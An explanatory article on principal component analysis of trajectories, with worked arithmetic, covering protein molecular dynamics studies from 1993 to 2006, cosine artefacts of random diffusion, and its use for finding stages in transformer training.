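# Essential dynamics: principal component analysis of trajectories, from protein simulation to stages in transformer training

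## Simulated motion, training checkpoints and principal components

Essential dynamics, or trajectory PCA, applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the successive states of a single system over time. PCA is a standard statistical method for finding the few directions along which a large set of numbers varies most. Biophysicists coined the name "essential dynamics" in 1993 for a way of separating the large collective motions of a simulated protein from the jitter of its atoms. By 2022 researchers were also using the method to study how neural networks learn. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* to look for stages in that learning. They recorded the outputs of small networks at thousands of moments during training, reduced each record to three coordinates, and interpreted certain bends and sharp points in the resulting curve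 as signs of a boundary between two stages.

Principal component analysis uses the same arithmetic for a protein and a network, but the two differ in what counts as a state and in how one state leads to the next.

### Two lists of states

A molecular dynamics simulation computes how the atoms of a molecule move. The program starts with a position and a velocity for every atom, calculates the force on each one, and uses that force and the atom's mass to update its position and velocity after a short time step. According to *Molecular Simulations of Polymer‐based Drug Nanocarriers*, the step has to be shorter than the fastest vibration in the molecule, which in practice means a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). Most biologically important changes of shape take microseconds or longer, so simulating one takes hundreds of millions of steps.

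Molecular dynamics simulations record motion in full atomic detail and at very fine time resolution (Hollingsworth and Dror, 2018, *Molecular dynamics simulation for all*). The records are large, even though programs save only some of the steps. Each saved state, or frame, lists three coordinates per atom, so a protein of 1,000 atoms produces 3,000 numbers per frame and 30 million over 10,000 frames. These numbers may include a slow hinge movement that opens and closes the protein, but no single coordinate shows it cleanly because every atom is also vibrating.

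Training a neural network also produces a list of states. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on example data. Researchers periodically save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints.

The networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence and computes an output at each position from that position and the ones before it. In text, the sequence consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model outputs one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results gives the probabilities for the next token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability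 that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions and texts. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, a model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln 5,000, about 8.5.

That vocabulary size comes from the language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained, which had about 3.36 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, or 5,000 in total. One can represent the network's state at each checkpoint by its parameters or by its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. For their main analysis of the language model, they used outputs, with 10,000 logits per checkpoint.

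The arithmetic is the same for both lists, but the processes that produce them differ. A protein in thermal equilibrium keeps returning to similar shapes, while a training run moves away from its random starting parameters and has nothing that corresponds to equilibrium.

### Stages, and why the loss may not show them

A stage of training is a stretch of steps over which the network changes in roughly one way, before and after which it changes in some other way. In its first 900 steps, for example, the model that Hoogland and colleagues studied learned which token tends to follow which; after that it began to use token positions and to pick up longer common sequences. Some switches between stages show in the loss curve as a plateau or a sudden drop, but others can be hidden because the loss is an average over many texts and many skills. If a thousand small abilities each arrive abruptly,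 but at different steps, the average comes down smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tested this idea on a model that learns to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the examples by the shape of their individual loss curves, the groups matched digit positions. The skill of carrying a digit appeared only when they also split each example's loss into the parts due to movement along separate directions in parameter space. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports a distinct transition early in the training of small models, and argues for purpose-built measures to detect such changes. Since a run with no stages would also have a smooth loss curve, a smooth curve can't show whether a run had stages, which is why people look for a summary of training that keeps more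 than one number per checkpoint.

### From a table of numbers to a few curves

Statisticians usually apply PCA to measurements of many separate individuals. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, illustrate it with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The direction of greatest variance is overall size, which accounts for 78.8% of the variance. The next is an aspect of shape, length relative to height and width, which accounts for 16.7%. Trajectory PCA uses the same procedure, but replaces the separate teeth with moments in the history of one object.

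The data matrix *A* has one column for each of the *T* saved times and one row for each of the *s* coordinates, so each column is a complete state. *A Retrospective on the Development of Methods for the Analysis of Protein* (Hayward, 2023) uses this layout for protein simulations, and Hoogland and colleagues use it for networks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) puts checkpoints in rows instead, which only transposes the formulas.

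Next, we average the columns to get the mean state and subtract it from every column, which gives the centred matrix *X*. Without centring, the leading direction would largely point from the origin to the average state and carry little information about change. Hoogland and colleagues write the covariance matrix as *AA*ᵀ (ᵀ denotes the transpose, which swaps rows and columns). This is a covariance only if the mean has already been subtracted from *A*, because covariance is measured around the mean.

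The covariance matrix is

*C* = *XX*ᵀ / (*T* − 1).

The covariance matrix has *s* rows and *s* columns. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is positive if coordinates *i* and *j* tend to be above their averages at the same times, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates. Some authors divide by *T*, or don't divide at all, which rescales the matrix but doesn't change the principal directions.

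Now take any direction, as a vector *u* of length one. The position of a centred state *x* along it is the product *u*ᵀ*x*, and the variance of that position over the whole run is *u*ᵀ*Cu*. The first principal component is the *u* that makes this variance as large as possible. Maximising it with the length of *u* fixed leads to the equation

*Cu* = λ*u*,

so *u* must be an eigenvector of *C*, a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks but does not turn aside. The factor λ, its eigenvalue, equals the variance along *u*. The second component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on down the list of eigenvalues. (Usage varies: Jolliffe and Cadima keep the term "principal component" for the resulting positions. Here it means the direction.)

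The position of the state at time *t* along component *k* is its score, *u*ₖᵀ*x*(*t*). Scores plotted against time make a score curve, and the scores on two components plotted against each other make a curve in the plane. The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Analysts often keep enough components to explain 70% of the variance, a cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima call common but subjective, or only the two or three that fit on a plot.

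Three properties of the procedure affect how to read such curves. First, the sign of a component is arbitrary, because −*u* satisfies the same equation as *u*, so a peak in a score curve could equally have been a trough. Second, shuffling the frames (the columns) does not change *C*. This is why the method, as Hayward notes of a close relative, also works on collections of crystal structures that have no order in time. Time matters only when someone connects the scores in sequence. Third, every saved state has equal weight. If half the checkpoints come from the first tenth of training, that tenth supplies half the weight in the mean and the covariance. This matters for networks because researchers often save checkpoints more densely early in training; Carroll and colleagues, for example, combined evenly spaced checkpoints with logarithmically spaced ones.

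### A worked example

Take a system with two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and five saved times. The average state is (4, 7).

| Time | *x* | *y* | *x* − 4 | *y* − 7 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −6 | −5.66 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | −3 | −1 | −2.83 | −1.41 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2.83 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 5.66 | 2.83 |

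The squares of the centred *x* values sum to 54, as do those of the centred *y* values, and the products of the two sum to 26. Dividing by *T* − 1 = 4 gives variances of 13.5 and a covariance of 6.5, so the matrix *C* has rows (13.5, 6.5) and (6.5, 13.5). Multiplying *C* by (1, 1) gives (20, 20), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (7, −7), so these two vectors are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 20 and 7. Scaled to length one, they are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). The first explains 20/27 of the variance, or 74%, and the second explains the other 26%. The score of the first state on the first component is 0.707 × (−2) + 0.707 × (−6) = −5.66, and the rest of the table is calculated in the same way.

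Without centring, the leading direction would have accounted for 93% of the total sum of squares and pointed within about two degrees of the line from the origin to (4, 7).

The second score falls until time 3 and then rises, but nothing special happens to the motion at time 3. The steps in *x* are −1, 1, 3 and 5, and those in *y* are 5, 3, 1 and −1, so the point moves with constant acceleration. Of the original coordinates, *x* turns at time 2 and *y* at time 4. If the same motion runs for one more step, to (17, 6), and the analysis is repeated on all six points, the turn in the second score moves to time 4. The path up to time 5 is unchanged, but the added point changes the mean and the components. A turning point in a score curve therefore depends on the whole record, and linking it to an event at that moment requires further evidence.

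### When states have millions of coordinates

Two coordinates allow at most two components. Usually there are far more coordinates than saved times, and then the number of times, *T*, sets the limit. After centring, the columns of *X* add up to zero, so the last column is minus the sum of the others, and the *T* columns span at most *T* − 1 dimensions. Along any direction perpendicular to all of them, every score is zero, and so is the variance. Similarly, two points lie on a line and three lie in a plane, however many dimensions the space has. So 5,000 checkpoints give at most 4,999 components with nonzero variance.

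The same fact makes the computation feasible. A covariance matrix for the 3,355,016 parameters of the two-layer language model would have about 11 trillion entries and take up about 45 terabytes at four bytes each. The *T* × *T* matrix *G* = *X*ᵀ*X* is much smaller. Its entry for times *i* and *j* is the dot product of the two centred states. For 5,000 checkpoints, it has 25 million entries and takes up about 100 megabytes.

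Suppose *v* is an eigenvector of *G* with length one and a positive eigenvalue μ, so that *X*ᵀ*Xv* = μ*v*. Multiply both sides by *X*:

*XX*ᵀ(*Xv*) = μ(*Xv*).

So *Xv* is an eigenvector of the large matrix *XX*ᵀ, with the same eigenvalue. Its squared length is *v*ᵀ*X*ᵀ*Xv* = μ, which means that the principal component is *u* = *Xv*/√μ. The scores are then

*u*ᵀ*X* = *v*ᵀ*X*ᵀ*X*/√μ = √μ *v*ᵀ.

The scores are therefore the entries of *v* multiplied by √μ, so there is no need to build the large matrix. In practice, software often gets the same result from a singular value decomposition, a factorisation of *X* that yields both sets of eigenvectors at once.

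In the worked example, *G* is a five-by-five matrix whose first row is 40, 12, −8, −20, −24. One of its eigenvectors is proportional to (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), with eigenvalue 80, which divided by 4 gives the earlier 20. Scaling that vector to length one and multiplying by √80 gives −5.66, −2.83, 0, 2.83 and 5.66, the first column of scores in the table. A score curve is therefore, up to scale, an eigenvector of *G*, which contains only comparisons between moments of the run. Two systems with nothing physical in common will have the same score curves if their matrices *G* agree.

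## Essential dynamics in protein simulation, 1993 to 2006

Principal component analysis applies the same arithmetic to every system, so any physical meaning in the components has to come from outside the method, and for proteins it came from statistical mechanics. In *Essential Dynamics of Proteins*, Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen (1993) argued that a protein moves freely in a few directions of large variance, and that the forces between its atoms hold it nearly fixed in all the others. They called the space spanned by these few directions the essential subspace and treated the remaining space as physically constrained.

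Kitao, Hirata and Gō had already applied PCA to a simulated protein in a 1991 paper, as had García in 1992, both with similar findings. Hayward thinks the 1993 paper reached more people because its vocabulary conveyed so well how few directions matter.

### The lysozyme simulations

Hen egg-white lysozyme is an enzyme made of a chain of 129 amino acids, or residues. A cleft in its surface holds the molecule it cuts. Amadei and colleagues analysed two simulations of the enzyme. Their own covered 1 nanosecond (ns, a billionth of a second) in vacuum at 298 K, with 2 frames saved per picosecond (ps, a thousandth of a nanosecond). A colleague in Zurich supplied the other, which covered 900 ps in 5,345 water molecules at 300 K, with 20 frames per picosecond.

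A simulated molecule drifts and tumbles as a whole, which changes its coordinates but not its shape. The researchers therefore shifted each frame to align its centre of mass with that of the first frame, then rotated it to minimise the squared distances between corresponding Cα atoms, the central carbon atoms of the residues, which together trace the chain's backbone. The exact procedure matters little for a compact protein, but Hayward and de Groot warn in *Normal Modes and Essential Dynamics* that the best fit can be ambiguous for a floppy molecule such as a short peptide, and that the fitting can then create changes of shape that never happened.

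From the fitted frames they computed the covariance matrix, which has 3*N* rows and 3*N* columns for *N* atoms. It had 387 rows for the Cα atoms alone and 3,792 for all atoms. Some earlier work had used a smaller *N* × *N* matrix, in which each entry is the average dot product of two atoms' displacements. That matrix shows whether two atoms move in the same or opposite directions, but it misses other kinds of coordination. If one atom moves along *x* whenever another moves along *y*, the dot product is always zero, while the 3*N* × 3*N* matrix has a nonzero covariance for that pair of coordinates. In 1993, finding the components of the 3*N* × 3*N* matrix took 24 seconds of processor time for the Cα atoms and 20.4 hours for all atoms.

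In the water simulation, the first 20 of the 387 Cα components accounted for 90% of the Cα motion, and the first 35 of the 3,792 all-atom components accounted for 90% of the all-atom motion. Motion here means total variance, the sum of the squared displacements from the average structure. Squaring gives large movements more weight, so one displacement of 1 nanometre counts as much as a hundred displacements of 0.1 nanometres. The Cα parts of the first eight all-atom components also matched the first eight components from the Cα atoms alone, which is why many later studies analysed only the backbone.

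The scores that had not yet settled into a steady fluctuation all belonged to the first ten components, as did those whose histograms departed from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. In a plot of the scores on components 1 and 2 against each other, the points filled a narrower region than independent movements would have. The scores on components 20 and 50 filled nearly the whole region expected for independent movements. PCA guarantees that two scores are uncorrelated over the record, but uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other. On a U-shaped curve, for example, the horizontal coordinate determines the vertical one.

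The leading components also looked relevant to the enzyme's function. The first five produced a large movement around the active site. Along the first, the two residues that carry out the reaction stayed rigid while the entrance to the cleft flexed, which might affect how molecules enter and leave. The vacuum simulation lacked this movement, and most of its large-scale motion was in one end of the chain. The researchers concluded that vacuum simulations are unsuitable for studying biologically relevant motion. But the vacuum simulation also had a few dominant components, so dominance alone isn't evidence that a motion serves a function.

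### Why a Gaussian counted as a constraint

The case for a constrained subspace has two parts. The first is that every near-constraint will turn up among the components of low variance. A constraint is a condition on the coordinates, such as a fixed bond length, which one can write as *G*(*x*) = 0. In a near-constraint, |*G*(*x*)| never exceeds some small number ε. For small movements around the average state ⟨*x*⟩, *G* changes in proportion to the movement along its gradient ∇*G*, which gives

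|∇*G* · (*x* − ⟨*x*⟩)| ≤ 2ε.

Multiplying the covariance matrix by the gradient gives

*C*∇*G* = ⟨(*x* − ⟨*x*⟩) [∇*G* · (*x* − ⟨*x*⟩)]⟩,

where the outer angle brackets denote an average over time. The factor in square brackets shrinks to zero along with ε, and so does the whole product. The gradient is therefore close to being an eigenvector of *C* with an eigenvalue of zero. For two atoms on a line joined by a rigid bond, the forbidden direction is the one in which they move apart, and the variance along it is zero.

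The converse needs a separate argument, because a direction can have low variance for other reasons, such as a simulation too short to explore it. This is where the Gaussian shape comes in. In equilibrium at temperature *T*, the probability of a configuration with potential energy *V* is proportional to exp(−*V*/*k*ᴮ*T*), where *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant. If a spring of stiffness κ resists a displacement *s*, its energy is κ*s*²/2, and the probability of *s* is proportional to exp(−κ*s*²/2*k*ᴮ*T*). This is a Gaussian with variance

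λ = *k*ᴮ*T*/κ.

Amadei and colleagues used this relation in reverse. If the scores on the remaining components have independent Gaussian distributions, the energy rises quadratically along each component, with stiffness *k*ᴮ*T*/λ. At 300 K, a standard deviation of 0.01 nanometres corresponds to a stiffness of about 25,000 kilojoules per mole per square nanometre, and a standard deviation of 0.1 nanometres to a hundredth of that. As λ approaches zero, the stiffness grows without limit. The essential coordinates then obey their own equations of motion, and the researchers hoped to simulate a protein in those few coordinates alone.

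The evidence has gaps. Histograms of individual scores can't establish that the scores are independent, and the paper supports independence mainly with a few plots of one component against another. A Gaussian shape is also fairly unsurprising, because each score is a weighted sum of hundreds of atomic coordinates, and sums of many loosely related quantities tend towards a Gaussian under a wide range of conditions.

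The assumption of equilibrium, which the paper states at the start of its theory, is more important. The energy can be inferred from a histogram only if the simulation has spent time in each region in proportion to its Boltzmann probability. This is plausible for the low-variance components, whose scores cross their whole range many times. But the score curves showed that some of the first ten components had not settled after 900 ps. Their histograms could be irregular because the energy surface has several minima, or because the simulation was too short to fill in the distribution. So the theory is best supported for the directions the researchers wanted to discard, and it doesn't apply to a training run, which has no equilibrium.

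### Normal modes and quasi-harmonic analysis

Normal mode analysis, an older method, finds collective motions without running a simulation. It minimizes the structure's potential energy, then calculates the second derivatives of the energy with respect to mass-weighted coordinates, which are each atom's displacements multiplied by the square root of its mass. The eigenvectors of this matrix of derivatives are the normal modes. Each mode oscillates independently at its own frequency ω with variance *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/ω², so the slowest modes have the largest amplitudes. The calculation assumes that the protein stays in a single bowl-shaped energy minimum. Hayward and de Groot call this assumption false at the temperatures where proteins function, since a protein then moves among many minima.

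Quasi-harmonic analysis, which Karplus and Kushick introduced in 1981, takes the mass-weighted covariance matrix from a simulation and interprets each eigenvalue as *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/ω², as if the protein had been vibrating at frequencies ω in a single harmonic energy well. Essential dynamics drops both the mass weighting and the vibrational interpretation. Mass weighting counts the squared displacement of a carbon atom twelve times as much as that of a hydrogen atom. Amadei and colleagues left it out because they wanted to know which positions the protein could reach, which is a question about geometry.

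Later work supported their refusal to treat the large motions as vibrations. Hayward describes a comparison of each component's fluctuation in a simulation with the fluctuation predicted from normal modes. In a vacuum simulation of BPTI, a small protein, only 12% of the components moved more than predicted, but they accounted for 98% of the total fluctuation.

In *A Kinetic Model for the Internal Motions of Proteins*, Amadei, de Groot and colleagues (1999) studied how a protein moves between energy minima. They took twenty structures from simulations of the B1 domain of protein G, a small and rigid bacterial protein fragment, and moved each to a nearby energy minimum. The leading directions of fluctuation in any one minimum matched those of the full simulation relatively poorly. When the researchers pooled the fluctuations from all twenty minima, the directions matched about as well as those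 from the two halves of the simulation matched each other. Ten minima taken only 1 ps apart did nearly as well as ten taken 100 ps apart. The leading scores spread out quickly for the first 1 to 3 ps and more slowly after that. The researchers proposed that the protein moves within one small energy well and then hops to the next, on an energy surface that is otherwise nearly flat. On this account, a long swing in a leading score is the sum of many hops, and a reversal need not mean that the protein has reached a boundary.

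### Comparison with crystal structures

If the essential subspace is a property of the protein and not of the simulation software, experiments should reveal the same subspace. Few proteins allow a good test, because researchers usually have only one or two experimental structures. T4 lysozyme, from a virus that infects bacteria, is an exception. By the late 1990s, crystallographers had published more than 200 structures of it and its mutants, in over 25 crystal forms. The protein consists of two compact lobes, called domains, joined by a long helix.

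de Groot, Hayward and colleagues (1998), in *Domain Motions in Bacteriophage T4 Lysozyme*, chose 38 of these structures, all from different crystal forms or from different molecules within one form, and ran PCA on them. The first component explained 86% of the variance and described the two domains closing on each other like a jaw, through 47 degrees between the most open and the most closed structure. The second described a twist of the domains through 16 degrees.

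They also ran three simulations of 1 ns each, from two different starting structures. To analyse these together, they subtracted each run's average before pooling the frames. Otherwise the differences between the averages would have influenced the components, which would have reflected where the runs began as much as how the protein moved.

The simulations reproduced both motions. In one simulation, the jaw opened 45 degrees beyond the crystal structure of the normal protein, slightly further than in any of the 38 structures. By Hayward's figures, the first five components of the pooled simulations contain about 92% of the squared length of the first crystal component. On average, the simulations agreed better with the crystals than with each other. De Groot and colleagues thought the simulations disagreed because each was too short to cover all of the available motion.

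Crystal structures are an imperfect standard because mutations and contacts between neighbouring molecules can hold a protein in shapes it would rarely take up in solution. The 38 structures also formed two clusters, open and closed, with only two structures in between, whereas the simulations moved freely through the intermediate shapes. Because the crystals and simulations have such different faults, their agreement is still good evidence that the closing and twisting motions are real. It is weaker evidence about any single component, because closing came first and twisting second in the crystal set, but twisting came first in the pooled simulations.

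### Driving a simulation along its own components

The plan to simulate a protein in its essential coordinates alone proved difficult to carry out. According to Hayward and de Groot, the large and small movements influence each other in complicated ways, even though PCA makes their scores uncorrelated. Researchers succeeded instead by keeping every atom in the simulation and pushing the protein along its leading components.

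Amadei, Linssen and colleagues (1996), in *An efficient method for sampling the essential subspace of proteins*, introduced this technique, essential dynamics sampling, on HPr, an 85-residue protein that helps bacteria take in sugar. A longer study of HPr followed the same year: de Groot, Amadei and colleagues (1996), in *An Extended Sampling of the Configurational Space of HPr From E. coli*. They began with an ordinary simulation of 350 ps and took the first three components from its last 300 ps. The driven simulation then ran as follows:

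1. The program records the current scores on the three components as the starting point.
2. It takes an ordinary simulation step and checks the distance from the starting point, measured in the three scores only.
3. If the distance has shrunk, the program moves the protein outwards within the three-dimensional subspace until the distance equals its previous value. All other directions are left alone.
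4. When the distance grows too slowly, the program makes the current position the new starting point and begins another cycle.

In an earlier study of a peptide, the researchers had let the growth fall to zero before starting a new cycle. HPr lost its folded structure under that rule, so they started a new cycle when the growth fell to 0.00025 nanometres per step, about a third of its usual rate at the start of a cycle.

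Over the first nanosecond, the driven protein covered new volume in the leading three dimensions about seven times as fast as the free one. Its average distance from the mean structure was 1.7 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), against 1.05 in the free simulation, and its energy was indistinguishable from the free protein's. The greater volume was expected because the program kept forcing the protein outwards, so the more important question was whether the new shapes were possible.

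Nuclear magnetic resonance experiments had provided upper limits for 1,108 distances between atoms in HPr. Five of the average distances in the driven simulation exceeded their limits by more than 0.1 nanometres, compared with seven in the free simulation. This check is not fully independent, because the researchers had first adjusted all the structures with extra forces that pulled the same distances towards the experimental values. They reported that the adjustment hardly changed the backbone's position in the essential subspace, so the large motions were at least compatible with the measurements. Two driven runs, each steered by components from a different short simulation, ended with leading components about as similar to each other as those of two free simulations, so the choice of steering directions had not dictated the result.

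### Stable subspaces and unstable components

These results depend on whether a second simulation would give the same components. Two groups argued that it would not. Clarage and colleagues (1995) compared the halves of a short simulation of myoglobin and concluded that a few hundred picoseconds was too short for the dynamics to settle. Balsera and colleagues (1996) compared the halves of a 470 ps simulation of actin, a protein of 375 residues, and found little agreement between their leading components.

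The standard reply distinguishes a subspace from the individual components that span it. Take the first *M* components *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ of one simulation and the first *M* components *b*₁, …, *b*ₘ of another. Their overlap is

*O* = (1/*M*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ · *b*ⱼ)²,

with both sums running from 1 to *M*. For a given *i*, the sum over *j* is the share of *a*ᵢ's squared length that lies inside the other subspace, and *O* is the average of these shares. It equals 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random subspaces in *n* dimensions it averages *M*/*n*. Many papers report the square root of *O*, the root-mean-square inner product (RMSIP), which makes the same agreement look better: an overlap of 0.5 becomes 0.71.

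Two sets of components can have an overlap of 1 even if no component in one set matches any in the other. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the components lay at 45 degrees to the *x* and *y* axes. The two components span the same plane as the two axes, so the overlap is 1, although each component has an inner product of only 0.71 with each axis (ignoring signs). The second score, *x* and *y* also turned at different times. Such rotations are most likely when two eigenvalues are close, because the variance is then nearly the same in every direction in the plane, and a little more data can change the components' directions substantially.

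de Groot, van Aalten and colleagues (1996), in *The Consistency of Large Concerted Motions in Proteins in Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, measured the overlap across thirteen simulations of the B1 domain of protein G, which has 56 residues and therefore 168 Cα coordinates. Six reference runs of 300 ps differed only in the atoms' initial velocities. A seventh lasted 1 ns. In four more the researchers changed one setting each, such as the temperature or the distance at which they cut off electrical forces, and they ran the last two in vacuum.

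| Simulation | Average overlap with the reference runs (*M* = 10) |
|---|---|
| Six reference runs, with each other | 0.49 |
| 1 ns reference run | 0.53 |
| Four runs with one changed setting | 0.47 to 0.52 |
| Vacuum, reduced charges | 0.48 |
| Vacuum, full charges | 0.37 |
| Random subspaces (*M*/*n*) | 0.06 |

An overlap of 0.49 is far above chance, but it also means that about half of each leading component, by squared length, fell outside the other run's ten-dimensional subspace. Changing a setting made no more difference than changing the initial velocities. De Groot and colleagues pointed out that such a comparison contains the errors of both runs, so each run must agree better with the subspace that an endless simulation would give. If the errors are independent, an overlap of 0.5 between two runs corresponds to roughly 0.7 with that ideal subspace. However, the comparison would miss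 any error common to all the runs, and they all started from the same crystal structure. The longer run did not do much better than the short ones. The researchers took this to mean that agreement rises quickly at first and then very slowly, and they declined to predict how long full convergence would take.

Amadei, Ceruso and Di Nola came to a similar view in 1999. According to Hayward's summary, the essential subspaces were stable in the 2 ns simulations of protein L and cytochrome *c*551.

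Longer simulations became feasible in the following years. Lange and Grubmüller (2006), in *Can Principal Components Yield a Dimension Reduced Description of Protein Dynamics*, used a 450 ns simulation of crambin, a protein of 46 residues, and 200 ns of T4 lysozyme. They took short fragments from each simulation, ran PCA on each fragment, and measured how much of the motion in the full simulation lay in the fragment's leading subspace. For each frame of the full simulation, with displacement *x* from the average and projection *P*(*x*) onto that subspace, they calculated the share |*P*(*x*)|²/|*x*|², then averaged it over all frames. They preferred this measure to the overlap *O*, which gives a mismatch in the tenth component as much weight as one in the first.

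For crambin, the first 14 of 138 Cα components from a 1 ns fragment described 67% of the motion over 450 ns, which was 86% of what 14 components from the complete record could describe. For T4 lysozyme, 30 of 492 components from a 5 ns fragment described about 84% of the motion over 200 ns, even though the protein took at least three distinct shapes and most short fragments covered only one. Components from the fragments described the variation among the 38 crystal structures almost as well. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure on a random walk in 200 dimensions, and the similarity stayed very low until a fragment covered more than half the walk. Early recovery of the subspace is therefore a property of proteins, since PCA does not produce it from just any record.

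Lange and Grubmüller found that individual components, unlike the subspace of the leading components, changed considerably from one stretch of simulation to another. At 500 ps their results resembled those of Balsera and colleagues. Much of the dispute had therefore been about two different objects, the individual components and the subspace. The critics were right that a few hundred picoseconds do not fix the directions of the leading components, but the subspace does settle sooner, as the defenders said. Lange and Grubmüller suggested that it does so because even a short simulation samples the fast, small movements thoroughly, which fixes the subspace those movements occupy. The slow movements must then lie in the remaining subspace, although the simulation hasn't yet sampled them well enough to separate one from another.

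This helps only if the subspace is large enough. Lange and Grubmüller recommended using 5 to 10% of the components, which for their proteins meant tens of dimensions. The best five-component representation of a typical T4 lysozyme structure was still off by about 4 ångströms. A plot of two or three scores uses far fewer dimensions than they recommended, and it shows the individual directions that were slowest to converge.

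They also disagreed with the earlier practice of analysing only the backbone, at least when the aim is to separate slow movements from fast ones. When they used only Cα atoms, the first component of crambin still contained rapid vibrations at around 20 cycles per picosecond. With all atoms except hydrogen, it contained only movements below 5 cycles per picosecond. Their geometrical explanation was that when a fast vibration involves both included and omitted atoms, part of it remains in the included coordinates, and PCA on those coordinates can no longer isolate it.

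They proposed comparing the two halves of a short simulation when no long one is available. The leading subspace of the first half predicted motion in the second half about as well as it predicted motion in the whole record, with a typical difference of 0.04.

### The method in current reviews

Reviewers still treat PCA as a standard tool. *Principal Component Analysis of Molecular Dynamic Trajectories* (Roccatano, 2025) calls it central to extracting information from complex datasets. Hayward notes that many rival methods have found little use with proteins, possibly because they do not improve dramatically on PCA of the atomic positions. He adds that recent simulations of tens of nanoseconds confirm that the leading subspaces are stable. He also describes a successful application to maltose-binding protein, whose two domains close around a sugar. Researchers took 26 of 17,205 components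 from a simulation without the sugar and used them to calculate how the protein would respond to the sugar's pull. The calculated motion closely matched the closure seen in crystals.

The reviews are more cautious about interpreting individual components. David and Jacobs (2014), in *Principal Component Analysis: A Method for Determining the Essential Dynamics of Proteins*, warn that researchers often interpret their results without knowing the method's limits. PCA uses only covariances, so it misses nonlinear relationships, and a few extreme frames can substantially change the first components. They advise collecting at least ten independent samples per coordinate, or 3,870 for the 387 Cα coordinates of hen lysozyme. The 1993 water simulation had about 18,000 frames, but they were 0.05 ps apart. Scores that drift over hundreds of picoseconds barely change between frames that close together,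 so the simulation provided only a handful of independent samples of those scores.

Hayward recommends comparing the subspaces from two parts of a simulation, or from two simulations of the same protein. He also cites a result, published by Hess in 2000, that the leading score curves are cosines under pure random diffusion. Similar curves from a protein simulation suggest that the run has not converged, but they do not prove that its subspace is unstable.

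## Why random motion also gives smooth curves with turns, 2000 to 2026

PCA produces smooth score curves with regular turns even when a system moves at random. In 2000, Berk Hess found that the score curves are cosines for a particle diffusing through many dimensions with no forces on it. The first curve rises or falls throughout the run, the second turns once, halfway through, and the third turns twice.

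*Fortuitous Correlations in Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (Palma and Pierdominici-Sottile, 2024) reports that Hess cited several published protein simulations whose scores resembled cosines and added new examples. Hess suggested that these simulations had been too short for the energy surface to shape the protein's motion. When a protein stayed in one energy well for long enough, the cosines disappeared. Hess also found that the eigenvalues of random diffusion fall off about as steeply as those of proteins, which Palma and Pierdominici-Sottile find more worrying. A steep fall was one of the original reasons for believing in an essential subspace, but free diffusion produces one without having any preferred directions.

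### Cosine content

In 2002 Hess turned the resemblance into a test for poor sampling. The cosine content of component *k* measures how closely its score *s*ₖ(*t*) follows the cosine that random diffusion would give. The manual of the simulation program GROMACS defines it, in *Covariance analysis*, as

*c*ₖ = (2/*T*) (∫ cos(*k*π*t*/*T*) *s*ₖ(*t*) d*t*)² / ∫ *s*ₖ(*t*)² d*t*,

with both integrals running from 0 to *T*. This is the squared correlation between the score and the cosine, so it lies between 0 and 1. The manual warns that if the first score resembles half a cosine wave and the second a full one, the analyst may be looking at noise.

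Protein researchers still use the test. *Dynamozones are the most obvious sign of the evolution of conformational dynamics* (2023) mentions 0.2, and sometimes 0.5, as the threshold. A high cosine content can create false energy minima when someone converts scores into energies. A cosine spends more time near its extremes, so its histogram has peaks there, and these look like minima. *Decipher the Mechanisms of Protein Conformational Changes Induced by Nucleotide Binding* (2013) describes such false basins and avoids them by restricting the analysis to 27 well-sampled angles, which brought the cosine contents of the first two components down to 0.11 and 0.16 in one simulation.

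A direction with a high cosine content may still be meaningful, as a tutorial from the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry notes. Palese (2015), in *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis*, likewise objected to treating short protein simulations as noise. Palese ran simulations designed to have high cosine content and found that the eigenvalues of their correlation matrices could still separate random correlations from real ones.

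The test also can't distinguish diffusion from steady, directed motion. A score that rises in a straight line has a cosine content of 96/π⁴, or 0.99. In the worked example near the start of this account, a point moved with constant acceleration and no randomness. If the point is followed continuously, its two scores have cosine contents of 0.99 and 0.92.

### Where the cosines come from

Suppose a point starts at the origin and takes *T* independent random steps ξ₁, …, ξ_T, which average zero and have a mean squared length of 1. After *t* steps its position is

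*x*(*t*) = ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₜ.

When random motion takes far fewer steps than the space has dimensions, any two steps are almost exactly at right angles. The steps also have almost the same length, as long as no small group of directions dominates the noise.

Three saved states are enough to show the pattern. Suppose they are joined by two perpendicular steps of equal length, so that they lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the plane of the steps. The first principal component runs parallel to the line from the first state to the last, and the scores along it are −0.71, 0 and 0.71. The second component is perpendicular to that line, with scores of −0.24, 0.47 and −0.24 (up to sign). For any two such steps, the first score moves steadily in one direction and the second turns in the middle.

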